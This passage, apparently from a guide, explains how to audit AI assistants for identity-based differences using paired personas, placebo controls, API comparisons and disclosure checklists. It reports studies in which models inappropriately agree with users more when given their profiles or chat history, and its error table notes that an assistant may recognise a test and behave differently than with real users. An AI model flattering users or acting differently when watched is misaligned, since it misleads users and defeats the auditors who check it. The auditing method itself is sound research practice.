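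In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found no significant difference after correction in any of their 36 planned comparisons in hiring, lending and medical triage. They based their margins on an earlier study in which models had ranked some minority applicants for charitable aid lower. For rankings, they could rule out a penalty as large as that study's in hiring, but not in lending or medical triage.

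They also planted artificial disparities in their data to check that the analysis could find them. The analysis estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. The auditor of the flight prices could do the same by adding $20 to one twin's fares and checking whether the test detects the increase.

### Placebo personas and irrelevant histories

An assistant might respond to any change in a profile, whatever the change means. A *placebo persona* tests this by differing from its twin only in a detail that should not matter. *Identity or Prompt Noise?* (2026), a study of AI-written code, tests ten generic nouns for a person alongside labels for gender, country and occupation. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) swaps neighbouring levels of age and class, which is expected to have little effect, and compares the other changes with these swaps.

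A placebo can also change how an auditor interprets a result. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank applications that were identical except for names suggesting different races, the models always ranked them equally. The models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the equal rankings don't by themselves show special care about race.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used placebos to find which parts of a user's history make a model agree with the user when it should not. They tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written for a particular invented user and containing a claim that called for correction or caution. The table shows how much each addition changed the rate of inappropriate agreement.

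| Added before the message | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The user's own one-paragraph profile | +7.0 |
| The profile of a very different user | +0.3 |
| A long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.5 |
| The user's own long conversation | +1.7 |
| A very different user's long conversation | +2.2 |

The small change in the second row was not significant, which rules out the possibility that any profile would have raised agreement. The third row shows that long context alone did not raise it. But in the last row, ordinary social conversation raised agreement even when it came from someone else. An auditor who gave one persona chatty fillers and the other maths questions could therefore measure a gap of more than 3 points that was unrelated to who the users were.

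These are averages over models that behaved very differently. The user's own profile raised inappropriate agreement by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles and conversations were synthetic, so the results do not measure how often real users experience this.

### Tracing a gap to its source

When a gap is clearly larger than the noise, the auditor can remove one signal at a time, such as the name, the inbox, the saved memories or the past chats. If the gap shrinks after the auditor disconnects the inbox, the inbox was contributing to it.

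Removing a signal can understate its effect when another signal carries the same information. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a profile alone raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points, but adding it to the user's own long conversation raised it by only another 1.8. An auditor who removed the profile from a well-used account might conclude that profiles have little effect. It is safer to also test in reverse, starting with an empty account and adding one signal at a time.

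The auditor should then run the same matched pairs in the app and through the API, and calculate

effect of the product = gap in the app − gap through the API

The difference between the app's gap and the API's needs its own significance test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids significantly more often to Black women than to white men when its reasoning mode was on, but not when it was off. Young and Matthews tested the change between the two modes and found that it was not significant after correction (*p* = 0.058). If the app's gap does differ from the API's, the auditor can switch off memory, search and connected apps one at a time to find the cause.

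A gap in prices may also come from the seller. The assistant may have searched differently for each persona, the seller may have returned different results for the same search, or the assistant may have chosen differently from the same results. If the auditor can see the search results, they can save them and use the API to give each persona the other's results. The average recommended fares might look like this:

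| | Wealthy persona's search results | Low-income persona's search results |
|---|---|---|
| Wealthy persona | $300 | $280 |
| Low-income persona | $220 | $210 |

The full gap is $90 ($300 − $210). With the same search results, the wealthy persona gets recommendations that are $80 or $70 more expensive, so about $75 of the gap comes from the assistant's choice. The other $15 comes from the search results. To find out why the search results differ, the auditor can run both personas' search terms in one clean browser. If the results still differ, the assistant's search terms caused the difference. If they match, the seller probably responded to something about the account. The assistant may choose differently through the API than in the app, so this split is only an estimate.

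### When an inference changes the advice

An assistant can infer an attribute without acting on it. *What gives you away*, a forum post, studies the inference using probes, which are small classifiers that read an attribute from a model's internal activity. The post tested 520 pairs of messages, made by changing one feature at a time in 48 ordinary messages, mainly on the small open model Llama 3.2 3B. Adding one emoji changed the predicted gender in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female. The average shift was about 18 times as large as the shift from random edits.

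In one example, a user asked how to stay calm during turbulence. Adding an emoji to the question made the answer focus more on anxiety and reassurance. Pushing the model's internal estimate of the user's gender back towards male, while keeping the emoji, removed the extra reassurance. This suggests that the inferred gender changed the answer, but it is a single example. Outside auditors cannot run this test on a closed product such as ChatGPT because they cannot alter its internal activity.

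Informal follow-up experiments in 2026 used GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. One simulated user mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and another mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Gemini estimated the first user's income at $800,000 to $1 million and the second's at about $85,000. Yet it suggested salaries of about $147,500 and $145,000, a difference of 2%. Claude showed a similar pattern, while GPT-5.6 declined to estimate an income.

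The models also gave consistent medical advice, telling users with names such as Emily, Jamal and Wei to take chest symptoms seriously in all 40 answers. Inferred identity had much more influence on suggestions for gifts, books and holidays. Chatty book requests with an emoji led to more romance novels, while blunt requests led to more science fiction and thrillers. Travel suggestions emphasised safety and wellness for users who seemed female, and adventure and nightlife for users who seemed male.

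These experiments are weak evidence about how large the effects are. Only the medical test had a reported sample size, and none had a measured noise floor. The medical test found no failures in 40 answers, but the models might still dismiss chest symptoms up to 7% of the time. An emoji also conveys a playful mood, which could explain the choice of books even if the models inferred nothing about gender. Still, the pattern is a good reason to include both kinds of request, because an audit limited to salaries and symptoms could miss most of the personalisation.

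### False alarms and misses

Many false alarms occur because the personas differ in more than the trait being tested. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 9,450 prompts in groups that should have differed only by race. In 91.5% of the groups, the wording differed in other ways too.

A single name can also create a gap. In one test by Young and Matthews, Gemma 3 12B rated pain 0.13 points higher for other groups than for a white man called Greg Baker, but only 0.01 points higher than for one called Todd Walsh. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, racial bias appeared to reverse, but the two racial groups in that test had different applications. When they compared groups with the same applications, the effect shrank from −0.32 to −0.01.

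When an audit misses a real difference, it is often because the measured outcome has little room to vary. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), a study of AI hiring tools, required qualifications affected applicants' scores in 39 of 56 combinations of job and model, but affected yes-or-no decisions in only 15. In a pilot by Young and Matthews, two models repeated the patient's own pain rating, so race could not have changed their answers.

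| Error | How it shows in the data | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm: mismatched prompts | The texts still differ after the auditor removes the cue | Compare the texts with a script before sending them |
| False alarm: one unusual name or account | The gap disappears without it | Use several of each and leave each one out in turn |
| False alarm: product experiment or model update | Twins disagree consistently, or all answers shift on one date | Assign accounts at random and send requests together |
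| False alarm: repeats counted as independent | The result loses significance when the auditor tests averages per request | Treat the request or account as the unit |
| False alarm: too many comparisons | The gap is absent from held-out answers | Correct for the number of comparisons and confirm on new requests |
| Miss: too few requests | The confidence interval includes gaps that matter | Calculate the sample size first, or report the result as inconclusive |
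| Miss: the cue had no effect | The assistant cannot identify the attribute, and no answers change | Check the cue and try another kind |
| Miss: no room for a difference | Nearly all answers are the same for everyone | Use a numerical outcome or borderline requests |
| Miss: opposite gaps cancel out | Large gaps for different cues or personas point in opposite directions | Report each one separately |
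| Miss: the assistant recognises the test | Real users show a gap that test accounts do not | Use natural requests and add a field audit |

### What an audit report must disclose

The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from an international group of government AI bodies, asks evaluators to disclose their purpose, method, the system tested, uncertainty, limitations and conflicts of interest. The same group's guide for outside evaluators, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), recommends checking automated ratings against human judgements and recording each change to the procedure. For a paired-persona audit, the report should include the following:

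- The difference that the auditor decided to count as discrimination, the reason, and the date of that decision.
- Every persona, cue and filler chat, with the results of the cue checks.
- The product, plan, settings, model version and dates, and whether the requests went through the app or the API.
- The number of requests, accounts and repeats, and how the auditor chose them.
- Refusals, invalid answers and blocked accounts, counted separately for each persona.
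- The rules for extracting prices or rating text, and how well any model judge agreed with people.
- The noise floor for each outcome, measured for both personas.
- Every comparison made, including those that found nothing, with the correction used and a confidence interval for each gap.
- The margin for any claim of no difference, and the smallest gap the audit could have detected.
- Whether the result applies only to the requests tested or to similar requests in general. NIST, the US standards agency, makes this distinction for benchmark scores in its report AI 800-3, because the two claims need different estimates of uncertainty.
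- Who paid for the audit, and any ties to the provider or its competitors.
- The code and data, apart from private information and some requests that the auditor keeps unpublished so that providers cannot train their models on them.
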